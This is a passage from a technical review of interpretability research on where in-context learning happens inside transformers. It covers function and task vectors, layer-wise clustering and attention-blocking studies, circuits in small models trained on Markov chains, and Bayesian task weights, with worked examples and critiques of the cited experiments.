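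For each head, they recorded its average output on prompts for a task. They then ran prompts with shuffled answers, such as "France, Tokyo; Japan, Paris; Egypt,", replaced one head's output with its saved average, and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose. In GPT-J, they kept the 10 heads with the largest average effect across tasks, out of 448. A task's function vector is the sum of those heads' average outputs for that task:

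v(task) = Σ over the chosen heads of (average output on that task)

Todd and colleagues add this vector to a hidden state, whereas Hendel and colleagues replace the state. The table gives average percentage accuracy on six tasks when the vector is added about a third of the way through each model.

| Model | No examples | With vector | Shuffled examples | With vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 5.5 | 57.5 | 39.1 | 90.8 |
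| Llama 2 70B | 8.2 | 83.8 | 52.3 | 96.5 |

These figures include only queries that the model answers correctly when it sees ten proper demonstrations, so they measure how much of an existing ability the vector restores. Adding the average hidden state instead of the function vector gave GPT-J an accuracy of only 9.5 percent without examples. The function vector also worked in ordinary sentences. After "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means", GPT-J gave an antonym of x 0.3 percent of the time without the vector and 67.7 percent with it.

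The two methods measure depth differently. Experimenters take a task vector from layer L and insert it at the same layer, so its effect depends both on whether the hidden state there encodes the task and on whether later layers can use it. A function vector sums the outputs of attention heads in several layers, mostly in the early-middle part of the model, and stays the same wherever it is added. Todd and colleagues found that its effect dropped sharply when they added it in late layers, so the drop must occur because the remaining layers can make little use of it.

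### Compression followed by expansion

Patching requires a separate test of every layer. Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *From Compression to Expansion*, a different team from the one behind *Layer-wise Representation Dynamics*, measured instead how tightly the states at the last separator cluster by task. Their measure is the task-distance normalised variance (TDNV):

TDNV = Σ over ordered pairs of different tasks (t, t′) of [var(t) + var(t′)] / [2 d²(t, t′)]

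Here var(t) is the average squared distance between the states of task t and their centre, and d²(t, t′) is the squared distance between the centres of two tasks. Suppose the states for naming capitals have a variance of 4, those for nationality adjectives have a variance of 6, and the squared distance between the centres is 20. The pair contributes (4 + 6)/(2 × 20) = 0.25, and the sum counts it in both orders, so TDNV is 0.5. A low value means the clusters are tight relative to the distance between them. Multiplying every state by the same number doesn't change TDNV, so layers can be compared even though their hidden states can differ in overall size.

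Five of the ten tasks used single letters (copy the letter, or give the next one, the previous one, the one two places on, or the uppercase form). The other five used lists of letters (give the first item, the last item, the length, or the first or last item in uppercase). The researchers wrote 100 prompts for each task, with 15 demonstrations per prompt, and used DeepSeek-Coder-7B for most experiments.

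TDNV fell through the early layers, reached its minimum at an intermediate layer and rose again towards the output. Jiang and colleagues call the fall compression and the rise expansion. Task-vector accuracy, measured with Hendel and colleagues' method, peaked at the same layer. Early-exit accuracy was low until about that layer and then climbed quickly. Researchers can therefore use TDNV to find the best layer for a task vector without patching.

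Maps of the attention links that most affected the answer fit this account. The strongest links were within the demonstrations in layers 1 to 14, led to the final token in layers 15 and 16, and mainly connected the query with the final token from layer 17 on. Tao, Chen and Liu (2024), in *Inference and Verbalization Functions During In-Context Learning*, divide the process differently, into inferring an answer and expressing it in the required labels. They too located these functions in specific layers, in models of up to 70 billion parameters.

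The state may still encode the task even as TDNV rises. For example, if one uppercase prompt ends with "c" and another with "f", their states must eventually favour "C" and "F". This increases the variance within the task, but a linear probe could still identify the task perfectly if the new variation lies outside the directions that separate tasks.

This explanation may not hold for the letter tasks, because the paper describes their query as fixed, with only the demonstrations changing. If all 100 prompts for a task ended with the same letter, they would also share an answer. Different answers then couldn't explain the late rise, and the tight clusters might reflect the answer instead of the task. But the paper later mentions averaging over different queries, so the design is unclear. It describes no fixed query for the list tasks, which produced the same fall and rise.

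#### More examples and wrong examples

More demonstrations lowered TDNV at every layer. To explain this, the researchers compared the average state for K demonstrations with the one that infinitely many would produce. Both the distance between the two and the spread around the average shrank roughly in proportion to 1/K. For one simplified attention layer, they proved that

average state with K examples = 1/(K+1) × (average with none) + K/(K+1) × (average with infinitely many)

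With 15 demonstrations, the state without examples has a weight of 1/16, or about 6 percent. The proof assumes independent demonstrations, and independence seems to matter in practice, since repeating the same demonstrations improved neither accuracy nor TDNV.

*Assessing the Limits of In-Context Learning beyond Functions using Partially Ordered Relation* (2025) describes a similar convergence for rules that rank some pairs of items but not others. Task vectors from prompts with up to 30 demonstrations formed fairly distinct clusters, but those from longer prompts overlapped, as expected if each additional example changes the state less.

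Jiang and colleagues also replaced some demonstrations with wrong pairs. Accuracy barely changed until about 40 percent were wrong, although TDNV had already risen at every layer. When all the pairs were wrong, the valley in the curve disappeared. A wrong pair near the end of the prompt did more damage than an early one, because correct pairs after an early error reduced its effect.

The researchers explain the tolerance for errors by noting that TDNV stays below 1 at error rates up to 40 percent, so the variance within tasks is still smaller than the distance between them. A threshold of 1 makes sense for an average over pairs of tasks, but the published formula is a sum. With five tasks, the sum has 20 terms, so a total of 1 would mean an average of only 0.05. The link between rising TDNV and falling accuracy doesn't depend on the threshold.

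#### Other models and training

The same curve appeared in Llama 3, Pythia and GPT-J, and in Mamba, which processes text without attention. Among Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters, the curve had a lower minimum in larger models, which also learned better from the examples.

Saved copies of the 6.7-billion-parameter model Amber show that the pattern comes from training. TDNV was the same at all layers when the weights were random, and the valley deepened as training went on.

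### Blocking attention to the examples

Another way to locate the task is to find the layer after which the model no longer needs access to the examples. In *Where does In-context Learning Happen in Large Language Models*, Sia, Mueller and Duh (2024) gave models five translations between English and French, labelled only "Q:" and "A:", followed by a sentence to translate. They set the attention scores of all tokens in the examples to minus infinity from a chosen layer onward, so that the softmax gave them no weight. Later positions could then use only the information about the examples that they had absorbed in earlier layers. The researchers repeated this for every starting layer.

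Blocking attention from an early layer onward left the models hardly able to translate. Performance recovered steeply when the blocking started a few layers later, and blocking from still later layers made almost no difference. In Llama 3.1 8B, performance levelled off at about layer 13 of 32 for French to English and layer 16 for English to French. In BLOOM 3B it levelled off between layers 15 and 20 of 30, and in GPT-Neo 2.7B not until about layer 25 of 32. The relative depths therefore range from about 0.4 to 0.8 for nearly the same task.

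Sia and colleagues attribute the gap between the two directions to the amount of English in the training data. If they are right, the layer depends on how strongly the examples must shift the model from its default output, as well as on how much processing it needs to recognise the task.

To check whether the model had simply finished with the whole prompt by then, the researchers also blocked attention to the sentence being translated. Performance then recovered at later layers and more gradually. In an earlier version of the work, *Where does In-context Translation Happen in Large Language Models* (2024), GPT-Neo and the original LLaMA 7B never fully recovered under this control. The models therefore still need the sentence after they no longer need the examples, which supports a separation between identifying the task and performing it.

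The steep recovery also seems to occur only on tasks that the model does well. Llama 2 performed poorly at writing programs from descriptions, and it improved only gradually as the blocking started later. StarCoder2, which specialises in code, improved abruptly at layer 19 in its 3-billion-parameter version and at layers 20 to 23 in its 7-billion-parameter version.

In this test, the task information can be spread across several positions after the examples. The words of the new sentence, the "A:" label and the translation so far may each hold part of it, and any French word the model has already produced also indicates the task. The plateau therefore marks the layer by which these positions together hold enough information from the examples. A program can stop computing the examples' states at that layer. With five examples and a plateau at layer 14 of 32, the researchers estimate that this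 avoids 45 percent of the computation.

### Exam subjects and grid puzzles

Doimo, Serra and colleagues (*The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, 2024) found that models given examples group questions by subject at a much shallower depth. They clustered the last-token states of 9,181 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects, without using labels. They then measured how well the clusters matched the subjects with the adjusted Rand index, which is 0 for a chance match and 1 for a perfect one. Without examples, the index stayed below 0.27. With five examples, it reached 0.82 in Llama 3 8B at about layer 4 of 32, and 0.72 in Llama 3 70B at layer 7 of 80.

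But the task in every prompt is to choose A, B, C or D, whatever the subject. The examples came from a set with only five questions per subject, so all the five-example prompts in a subject contained the same five questions in different orders. Their states could cluster in early layers even if the model had only picked up the shared vocabulary. The clustering is therefore weak evidence that a model recognises an abstract subject a tenth of the way through its layers.

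Near the middle of Llama 3 8B, the number of clusters fell from 60–70 to 10–20. In the later layers, the clusters barely matched the four answer letters when the prompt contained examples. The index for letters stayed below 0.05, while a fine-tuned version with similar accuracy reached about 0.25. Doimo and colleagues point out that a flat boundary can separate answers that don't form distinct clusters. The same caution applies to TDNV, which also depends on how tight the groups are.

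*ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) uses tasks that are harder to recognise from their wording. Each task is a puzzle with three pairs of coloured grids, written as rows of numbers, and the model has to infer the rule that turns each input grid into its output grid. A program generated 1,600 puzzles, each combining a layout, a selector that picks out objects, and an action such as recolouring, removing or moving them. The researchers recorded the model's internal state at the closing bracket of the third example and averaged it over eight sets of examples for the same rule.

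The score is the probability that a puzzle lies closer to another with the same action than to one with a different action, so chance is 50 percent. In Qwen3.5-27B, it rose from 61.6 percent at layer 0 to 73.4 percent at layer 39, and was still 70.5 percent at the last layer. Layer 0 is presumably the output of the first layer, since the bracket's embedding is the same in every prompt. In the early layers, the states separated more clearly by layout than by action.

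Puzzles with the same action may also look alike, so the researchers also compared only puzzles with similar grid sizes, colours and numbers of changed cells. Scores then fell substantially in the early layers, but only from 73.4 to 71.6 percent at the peak. Under the same restriction, these visual features alone gave 60 percent, which is the floor in Garg's terms. The model's states exceed it by about 12 points.

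Separation by action is much less than knowing the rule. The model solved 63 percent of the test grids, but it solved all ten grids for only 23 percent of the puzzles. Mondorf and colleagues describe the link between the clusters and the model's behaviour as correlational because they didn't alter the states to see whether the answers changed.

The late decline may be small here because of the position measured. The third example ends before any query appears, so the model has nothing to answer yet. If producing an answer causes the expansion at the last separator, there should be little expansion at this bracket. The models, tasks and measures differ too much for this comparison to be conclusive, but measuring one model at both positions would test the explanation directly.

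### What one vector can't carry

For some tasks, the patching method fails at every layer. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (Dong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) combines a task with its reverse, as in "a → A, B → b, c → C, D →". The model has to switch each letter's case, so every query still has exactly one correct answer. The table gives accuracy in percent for Llama 7B with ten demonstrations.

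| Task | Vector, one direction | Vector, reverse | Examples, mixed | Vector, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowercase and uppercase | 91 | 99 | 100 | 55 |
| Present and "-ing" form | 95 | 97 | 80 | 41 |
| English and French | 84 | 70 | 54 | 35 |
| Antonyms | – | – | 83 | 73 |
| Copying | – | – | 100 | 98 |

In the first row, which is the clearest, the model performs the mixed task perfectly from examples, but with a task vector it produces the right letter with almost random capitalization. In the translation row, the model performs poorly even with examples, so less of the failure is due to the vector.

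Dong and colleagues propose that an injected task vector acts like a single demonstration that blends the original ones. In a simplified transformer without the softmax, one demonstration with input x and output y yields an estimated rule W proportional to y xᵀ. This matrix has rank one, so every output it produces is a multiple of y.

Such a matrix can't swap two arbitrary vectors. If it turns x into y and y into x, both must be multiples of the same vector, so y = cx for some number c. Applying the matrix twice multiplies x by c² and must return x, so c is 1 or −1. The only possible swaps are therefore copying (y = x) and reversing the sign (y = −x). The researchers identify these with copying and antonyms, the two tasks in the table on which the vector did well.

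The prediction fits the results, but a real language model has nonlinear layers and stored knowledge, so a vector could select a stored rule such as "change the case". The dummy query offers a simpler explanation. If the dummy is lowercase, the last arrow may hold only "make it uppercase", because that is all the dummy requires. The vector would then fail on uppercase queries and score about 50 percent overall. It would still work for copying and antonyms, which follow the same rule in both directions. Checking whether the errors depend on the dummy's case would help distinguish the two explanations.

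Using more vectors helps a little. Dong and colleagues kept some demonstrations in the prompt and replaced the state at every arrow instead of only at the last. On mixed tasks with four demonstrations, Llama 13B scored 67.2 percent with no vector, 70.4 percent with one and 72.5 percent with one at every arrow.

Later work has extended the limit. *Rules Amortize, Pairings Don't* (2026) concludes that fixed task representations face a provable rank limit on two-way word pairings, even if researchers train the vectors instead of extracting them. It also concludes that rules, unlike these pairings, can transfer out of the prompt. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* proves a related limit for tasks that vary in more independent directions than the task vectors span.

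So we can't conclude from low task-vector accuracy at a layer that the model hasn't worked out the task by that layer. On the letter-case task, accuracy would stay low at every layer, although the model has plainly worked out what to do.

### Why "the middle layers" is too general

*Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) summarises earlier findings as showing that function vectors "tend to emerge in middle layers". This fairly describes the last position in a prompt made of short pairs, but that position depends on other positions, which may hold the task in earlier layers.

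*Contextualize-then-Aggregate* cuts attention links between positions in Gemma-2 2B to trace how the model works out a task from examples. The first test kept only the links from each example's input to its output, and from the outputs and the query to the last separator. The model retained at least 85 percent of its original accuracy on three of five tasks, but less than 60 percent on naming capitals and on capitalising words. Restoring links between examples, such as from "Paris" to "Tokyo", brought the model back to at least 90 percent of its original accuracy with ten examples.

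The links between examples worked mainly in the lower half of the layers, while most links to the last separator worked in the middle and upper layers. When the researchers replaced the information flowing from the outputs with information from other valid examples of the task, the model still performed well. This suggests that the information the last separator receives from "Tokyo" is mainly about the task rather than the city, so the state at "Tokyo" may hold the task some layers before the last separator does.

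The prompts are also unusual in that they repeat one format, mark where the answer belongs, and nearly always have a single-token answer. The tasks come from a short list, and many can be told apart by the kind of answer they need. States for "give the uppercase letter" and "give the next letter" may differ only because one task's answers are capitals. Todd and colleagues found that function vectors often do encode the set of possible outputs, but that a vector rebuilt from this information alone doesn't reproduce the full effect. TDNV can't separate information about possible outputs from other information about the task, because any consistent difference between two tasks lowers it.

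An ordinary paragraph has no separator at which the model must represent the task, and often has no single task. A reader of a news article about Egypt may expect a date, a name or a quotation next, and that expectation changes with every word. The layer at which a task vector works best is therefore weak evidence of the layer at which a model makes this kind of prediction.

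## How do small transformers divide a synthetic task among their layers?

Small transformers trained on artificial data mostly follow the same order. Their lower layers process the individual items in the prompt, attention combines the results, and the upper layers turn the combination into a prediction. The depth of each step depends on the task as well as the network. In one set of 12-layer models, the work on individual items finished at layer 1 for the simplest task and at layer 5 for the hardest.

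Artificial data also allow a stricter test of task vectors, because researchers can calculate how probable each task should be given the examples. They can do this for a set of loaded dice, but not for a task such as "name the capital" after two examples.

### A fixed transformation and a changing rule

In *How Do Transformers Learn In-Context Beyond Simple Functions?*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2023) trained 12-layer transformers on regression problems with two parts. Each input x is a list of 20 random numbers. A small neural network, Φ, turns it into another list, and the label is a weighted sum of that list:

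y = w · Φ(x) + noise

Φ is the same in every prompt, but the weights w are new each time. The transformer sees up to 40 labeled inputs and has to predict the label of the next one. It can store Φ in its own weights, but it has to infer w from the prompt. The capitals prompt likewise draws on both the model's weights and the examples.

The best method is to compute Φ(x) for every input and then fit w by ridge regression, a version of least squares that favours small weights. The trained transformers were almost as accurate as this method. To find out whether the transformers also performed these two steps in the same order, the researchers trained linear probes at every layer.

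At the input positions, Φ(x) was easiest to read at layer 1 when Φ had one layer, and at layers 3, 4 and 5 when Φ had two, three and four layers, respectively. It appeared at the label positions around layers 5 and 6, which suggests that attention copies each transformed input to its label's position. Φ(x) then became harder to read, while the ridge-regression prediction became easier to read up to the last layer. The division was especially clean in the model with a four-layer Φ, with the transformation complete at layer 5, the copying at layer 6 and the fitting from layer 7 on.

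Probes can't show that the upper layers do the fitting, so Guo and colleagues also tested those layers separately. They cut a model at layer 4 and gave the upper part ordinary linear problems, without Φ, through a small trained input adapter. When the adapter was a one-layer transformer, the upper part solved the problems almost optimally. The adapter by itself did no better than a trivial guess, so the upper layers must have done most of the fitting. A purely linear adapter gave worse results, which suggests that the upper layers need input in roughly the format that the lower layers produce.

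The researchers also proved that a transformer can carry out this method, computing and copying the transformation with two more layers than Φ has and using further layers for the regression. The number of regression layers grows with the accuracy required. The boundary between "lower" and "upper" layers therefore depends on how many steps the transformation takes, and doesn't naturally fall at a third or half of the depth.

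### Four ways to predict a Markov chain

In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) studied two-layer transformers, which are small enough that researchers can trace how all their steps connect. Before training, they drew K Markov chains at random, each with its own table of probabilities for moving between ten states. They used one of these chains to generate each training sequence of up to 256 states, and trained the network to predict every next state.

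One approach is to count. Suppose the sequence has 200 states so far, 40 of them 7s. The current state is 3, which has occurred 20 times before and was followed by 7 on eight of those occasions. The two counting rules in the study give these probabilities that 7 comes next:

from single states: (40 + 1) / (200 + 10) = 0.20

from pairs: (8 + 1) / (20 + 10) = 0.30

The added 1 and 10 keep the estimates moderate when the sequence is short. Counting pairs is better because the next state depends on the current one. Both rules work on any chain, including those outside the training set.

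Alternatively, the network can store the K tables in its weights and use the sequence to recognise which chain produced it. Recognising one of 64 chains takes only six bits, whereas counting pairs means estimating 90 independent probabilities, so recognition works with shorter sequences. It fails on chains that the network hasn't stored. To recognise a chain, the network can again use the frequencies of single states or of pairs.

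Gibson and colleagues found all four strategies in their networks. To identify the circuits, they replaced the vector carried by one connection at a time with an average over many sequences and measured how much the prediction changed.

| Strategy | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Count states | Attention averages over the sequence, and the feed-forward step turns the average into a prediction | Little or no role |
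| Recognise the chain from states | Attention averages over the sequence, and the feed-forward step starts to combine the average with the current state | The feed-forward step finishes retrieving the stored table |
| Count pairs | Attention copies the previous state into each position | Attention finds earlier occurrences of the current state and averages what followed |
| Recognise the chain from pairs | Attention copies the previous state, and the feed-forward step encodes the pair | Attention averages the encoded pairs, and the feed-forward step decodes the average |

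The circuit that counts pairs is a statistical version of the induction head. The circuit in the last row, which the researchers call encoder-pool-decoder, had not been described before. It computes

φ = average over positions of λ(previous state, state)

prediction = ψ(current state, φ)

where λ is the encoding that layer 1 produces and ψ is the feed-forward step of layer 2. The pooled vector φ is a task vector, because it represents the chain and not the current state.

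The encoding has to be nonlinear. For example, ABABABAB and AABBAABB are both half As and half Bs, so if λ were only the sum of one vector for the previous state and another for the current state, its averages for the two sequences would be almost identical. Layer 1 therefore needs a feed-forward step that gives a pair such as AB its own vector, so that the average can reflect how often each pair occurs. The circuit uses both attention steps and both feed-forward steps, which explains why networks of this kind need at least two layers to show all four strategies.

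A patching experiment supports this account. The researchers saved the output of layer 2's attention step on a sequence from one chain and inserted it into a run on a sequence from another. The network then predicted the next state using the first chain's table and the second sequence's current state. Results from linear decoders also suggested that φ represents how probable each stored chain is and does not directly represent the pair frequencies.

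The researchers also report that the mutual information between φ and the identity of the chain rose during training, towards its maximum of log₂ K bits. As in the networks that Goldfeld and colleagues studied, this is probably because the vectors for different chains moved further apart, not because they came to hold more information. For a network trained on 64 chains, a two-dimensional map of the vectors shows diffuse clouds early in training and separate clusters later.

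In this network, φ exists only between the two steps of layer 2. The hidden state after layer 1 holds separate pairs that attention has not yet pooled, and the hidden state after layer 2 is ready for the output layer. An experimenter who recorded states only after whole layers could therefore miss the clearest form of the task vector. Deeper networks can carry a similar vector through several layers, so it can be easy to find in their middle layers.

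### How diversity and training time choose the circuit

Almost every network began by counting single states. Networks trained on fewer than about 94 chains then learned to recognise those chains, at first from single states and gradually from pairs. Networks trained on more chains switched abruptly to counting pairs, which also worked on new chains. With further training, many of these networks later switched to recognising the training chains and lost their ability to generalise. The researchers estimate that networks trained on more than about 7,000 chains would keep counting pairs indefinitely. They extrapolated this figure from how the time before the later switch grows with the number of chains. Extrapolating from the share of chains memorised instead gives about 5,000.

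Gibson and colleagues explain the threshold at 94 as a race between two circuits, one that memorises the chains and one that counts pairs. Memorising more chains takes longer, while the time needed to form the pair-counting circuit hardly depends on K. Once one circuit predicts better, training gives it more influence over the output, which weakens the training signal for the other.

Of 64 networks trained on 94 chains with different initial weights, some formed the pair-counting circuit early, and the others had not formed it after 50,000 steps. Slowing only the learning of attention to the previous state roughly doubled the threshold. Giving the chain's identity directly to layer 2's feed-forward step, which makes memorising easier, raised it about tenfold. Slower learning doesn't change what the architecture can represent, so a lack of capacity can't explain the threshold.

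The model switches abruptly to counting pairs because the circuit's two attention steps depend on each other. Layer 2 can't find useful matches until layer 1 copies the previous state, and that copy is of little use until layer 2 uses it to find matches. In a simplified transformer, the researchers identified two weak statistical biases that start the process. One is that a random chain is slightly more likely than average to return to the state it was in two steps earlier, which rewards a little attention to the previous position. As their theory predicted, removing this bias from the data made that attention grow with the square of training time instead of in direct proportion to it.

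Capacity probably sets the upper threshold. In a simplified version of the encoder-pool-decoder circuit, adding a hidden layer to the encoder hardly changed the number of chains at which memorising stopped being worthwhile, but removing one from the decoder cut it by a factor of ten. This threshold also grew roughly exponentially with the length of the pooled vector, up to a length of about 100, which is enough to hold the whole 10 × 10 table. So the difficult part is turning a task vector into the right predictions, which happens in the upper layer.

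When the pooled vector had about 100 numbers and the training data included enough chains, the stripped-down network learned to count pairs without an induction head. The full transformer could do the same when the researchers forced its second attention step to average uniformly and made its states large enough. An experimenter therefore can't determine from the layer where pooling happens whether a network recognises stored tasks or works out new ones, but can find out by testing the network on new chains.

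### Mixture weights that follow the evidence

*Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* uses deeper networks, with 16 layers for linear regression and six for dice, Markov chains and brackets. Its central claim is that hidden states contain the probabilities a Bayesian calculation would assign to the training tasks.

Suppose that training used two dice equally often. One shows six with probability 1/2 and the other with probability 1/6. Each six makes the first die three times as likely relative to the second, so three sixes in a row move the odds from 1 to 1 to

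(1/2 ÷ 1/6)³ = 27 to 1

The posterior probabilities (those after this evidence) are 27/28 (0.96) and 1/28 (0.04). The best prediction weights the two dice by these probabilities, which gives 27/28 × 1/2 + 1/28 × 1/6 = 0.49 for another six. If the next roll is instead a two, which the first die shows with probability 1/10 and the second with probability 1/6, the odds in favor of the first die fall to about 16 to 1.

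According to the paper, the hidden state at each position is approximately

mean state + Σ over tasks of (weight × task vector) + token vector

with weights close to the posterior probabilities. The mean state is an average over all sequences at that position. A task vector is the average state late in sequences from one task, minus the average over all tasks. The token vector depends only on the current token. For the two dice, the task vectors must be opposites, v and −v, because their average is zero. Before any roll the weights are equal, so the vectors cancel. After three sixes, they add up to (27/28 − 1/28)v, or 0.93v.

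In tests on models with three training tasks, the weights closely followed the calculated posterior. In a middle layer of the Markov model, the chain with the largest weight was the most probable one at nearly every position tested.

The researchers also changed the states by replacing the combined task vectors at each position with a random mixture, then compared the model's output with the prediction that this mixture implies. In the Markov model, the average mismatch (measured as KL divergence) fell from 0.23 to 0.06. Predicting from only the most heavily weighted chain would have left a mismatch of 0.09. When they relabelled the task vectors or rotated them at random within the same plane, the mismatch averaged between 0.14 and 0.20. This is strong evidence that later layers blend the tasks according to their weights rather than simply picking the most likely one.

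### The layers where the sum holds

A sum of separate task and token vectors fits some layers better than others. The table gives two measurements taken at the end of the sequence in the six-layer Markov model, with layers numbered from 1. The middle column is the share of the variation in hidden states that the chain and the current state together don't explain. The last column is the share of the explained variation that the sum doesn't capture.

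| Layer | Not explained by chain and current state | Missed by the sum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.7% | under 0.1% |
| 2 | 7.1% | 0.4% |
| 3 | 2.9% | 1.9% |
| 4 | 1.2% | 12.5% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 42.0% |
| 6 | 0.5% | 51.2% |

In the upper layers, the chain and the current state determine the hidden state almost completely, but the hidden state is no longer a simple sum of one part for each. This is because the model has to predict the next state. One chain may make 4 likely after 2 but unlikely after 5, and another may do the opposite, so a hidden state that encodes the probabilities of the next state can't consist of separate parts for the chain and the current state.

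A regression analysis supports this explanation. In layers 3 and 4, the chain's identity explained about 70 percent of the variation that the current state and the model's output scores did not, but in layer 6 it explained only 42 percent. The corresponding figure for the output scores rose from about 5 percent in the first two layers to 86 percent in the last. Part of that rise is inevitable because the model computes its output scores from the last hidden state.

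In the last layer, however, the mixture weights followed the posterior even more closely than in the middle. So although the last layer's state is one of the least like a simple sum, it is also one of the most accurate in the probabilities it contains. Jiang and colleagues' measure of clustering could have the same problem, since it also gets worse when states begin to vary with the answer.

The researchers limit their claims to a band of middle layers, which they chose mainly by how well the task vectors fit new sequences. The band covers layers 2 to 5 of 6 for dice, 3 to 5 of 6 for Markov chains, and 10 to 13 of 16 for regression. The regression band starts at a relative depth of 0.63, which is already near the end of the dice band.

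### New tasks in other directions

To study new tasks, the researchers trained models on three common tasks, which supplied 90 percent of the sequences, and up to 1,024 rare ones, which supplied the rest. With few rare tasks, the models predicted by mixing the tasks they had stored. This has limits, since mixing stored dice, for example, can't produce every possible die. With many rare tasks, the models used counts of states or pairs, or a regression estimate, which also works for tasks outside the training set.

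In the Markov model, the change came at roughly 150 rare tasks. Quadrupling the size of the hidden states moved it to nearly 400. But when the researchers kept each rare task's share of the training data constant, the model still mixed stored tasks when there were as many as 256 rare ones. The change therefore depends mainly on the amount of data per task, and less on the number of tasks. The same could be true of the threshold at 94 chains, since doubling the number of chains in that experiment also halves the number of sequences from each.

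The information a model uses for new tasks lies in directions nearly orthogonal to the task vectors. The researchers showed this by suppressing each set of directions in the middle layers. The table gives the performance lost as a percentage of the model's gain from context, so at 100 percent the context no longer helps.

| Model | Task vectors suppressed: common tasks | Task vectors suppressed: new tasks | Other directions suppressed: common tasks | Other directions suppressed: new tasks |
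|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dice | 211 | 12 | 4 | 96 |
| Markov | 132 | 13 | 2 | 100 |
| Regression | 84 | −1 | 3 | 85 |

Some figures exceed 100 because the researchers subtracted 1.5 to 2.5 times the relevant part of the state, which can make predictions worse than they would be without context. They found the "other directions" by searching for those that most worsened predictions on rare tasks, so large losses on new tasks are not surprising. The small losses on common tasks are more informative because the search used no data from those tasks.

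The right angle alone would mean little, since two small sets of random directions in a 128-dimensional space are nearly always close to perpendicular. But early in the Markov model's training, the directions that mattered for new tasks overlapped with the task vectors five to nine times as much as expected by chance, and this overlap fell to chance level as the model learned to handle new tasks.

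The Markov model's early layers also hold useful information that is hard to read out. Simple statistics of the sequence, mainly the pair frequencies and the current state, explained at most 4 percent of the variation along the "other directions" in layers 1 to 3, 61 percent in layer 4, and about 80 percent in layers 5 and 6. Yet suppressing those directions in layer 1 or 2 removed the whole benefit of context on new tasks. The early layers must hold something that the later counts depend on, in a form that these statistics don't capture. Looking only for readable counts would have located this computation several layers too late.

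### Sequences that are harder to summarise

The dice and Markov models can discard most of their input. For a known set of dice, the probability of each die is a sufficient summary of all earlier rolls. For Markov chains, the model also needs the current state. The averaging in Gibson and colleagues' circuit likewise relies on a summary being sufficient, because the order of the pairs doesn't matter once the network has encoded them.

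*Task Vector Geometry* also tests chains with a longer memory, including a set in which each symbol depends on the previous ten. In a middle layer, the identity of the chain and the current symbol left 90 percent of the variation in hidden states unexplained. Using the last ten symbols instead of only the current one reduced this to 8 percent. The account therefore still holds if the token vector can represent a longer stretch of text. The weights best matched the posterior one layer deeper with a memory of three symbols than with a memory of one or two, presumably because counting longer patterns takes more computation.

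The bracket task doesn't fit the account. Each hidden task is a balanced string of 20 brackets, such as "(()())…", and the experimenters scatter its characters in order among random digits. They expected the number of brackets still open to be a compact summary. That number left 58 to 84 percent of the variation in hidden states unexplained, depending on the layer, whereas the full list of brackets so far left only 2 to 4 percent. A probe on the last layer's states distinguished all 35 possible beginnings of seven brackets with 98.6 percent accuracy.

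The researchers conclude that the task has no compact summary, so the model keeps the whole history. This conclusion may be too strong. If a model has to recognise one of a limited set of training strings, every bracket so far is evidence of which string it is. The beginnings "(())(" and "()()(" both leave one bracket open, but they rule out different strings, so a model that tracks the posterior should distinguish them. Once it has identified the string, it needs only the number of brackets so far. If all 16,796 possible strings were equally likely, the number of open brackets and the number so far would be enough to predict the next one.

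The experiment shows that a task vector plus a vector for the last few tokens can't describe the hidden states of every transformer. It is weaker evidence against the posterior account. Comparing a model trained on a few strings with one trained on all of them would help test that account, because only the first model could predict better by remembering a string's exact beginning.

### The same test on 12 pretrained models

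The researchers repeated the geometric measurements on 12 pretrained language models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. They used 12 word tasks from Todd and colleagues, including naming capitals. Each prompt contained 20 examples, and they recorded the state at the separator after the query.

The states fitted the task vectors best at a relative depth of 0.41 to 0.71. In a test with five possible tasks, the right task had the largest weight about as often as expected by chance after one example, at least 97 percent of the time after four, and every time after 20. These results included Llama 3 8B, whose median accuracy on the 12 tasks was only 8 percent, so a state can clearly indicate the task even when the model rarely gives the right answer.

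For comparison, the researchers invented unusual tasks, such as giving the first letter of a word or spelling the answer backwards. In 11 of the models, the task vectors explained at most 12 percent of the variation in the states for these prompts, compared with 51 to 67 percent for the ordinary tasks. The exception was Gemma 3 4B, where they explained 41 percent for the unusual tasks but nearly as much for ordinary prose.

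This resembles the separation between stored and new tasks in the small models, but it has a simpler explanation. The researchers built the task vectors from the ordinary tasks, so states from any task they left out, even a familiar one, might fit poorly. A better control would leave out one ordinary task and check whether its states fit better than those of the unusual tasks. The researchers also didn't suppress any directions in the pretrained models, so it is unknown whether these models use the two sets of directions separately.

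A test with personas is harder to reconcile with the posterior account. The prompts listed statements by one of three characters, including a psychopath and someone interested in science. When the statements were the psychopath's, that character's weight at layer 6 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct rose from 0.33 with no statements to 0.40 after one, 0.60 after 16 and 0.95 after 128. In prompts that mixed 32 statements from these two characters, each character's weight rose almost in proportion to its share of the statements.

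A posterior should favor the character with more statements much more strongly than a proportional weight does. Suppose each statement is only twice as likely to come from its own character as from the other. With 24 statements from one and eight from the other, the odds would be 2¹⁶, or about 65,000 to 1, and the weight would be close to 1. A proportional weight looks more like an average of what the statements are about. Averaging would also explain why the pattern appears so early, at layer 6 in this model and at layer 1 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

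## Do deeper layers encode larger structures in artificial languages?

In transformers trained on artificial grammars, larger phrases usually become readable at deeper layers than smaller ones. Sometimes each layer handles one level of the grammar, but researchers have found this only where every sentence has the same tree shape. When the shape varies, as it does in natural language, the largest phrases become readable around the middle of the network, and next-token prediction keeps improving in later layers. The evidence is much weaker for semantic roles, such as who did something and to whom.

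### Phrases in a context-free grammar

A context-free grammar consists of hidden symbols, visible tokens, a start symbol, and rules that each replace one hidden symbol with a sequence of symbols. *Context-Free Recognition with Transformers* (2026) gives a formal definition. The grammar is called "context-free" because a rule applies regardless of what is on either side of the hidden symbol. The rules below come from a grammar that Allen-Zhu and Li used for their experiments in *Physics of Language Models* (2023). The tokens are 1, 2 and 3, and the larger numbers are hidden symbols.

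12 → 9 8

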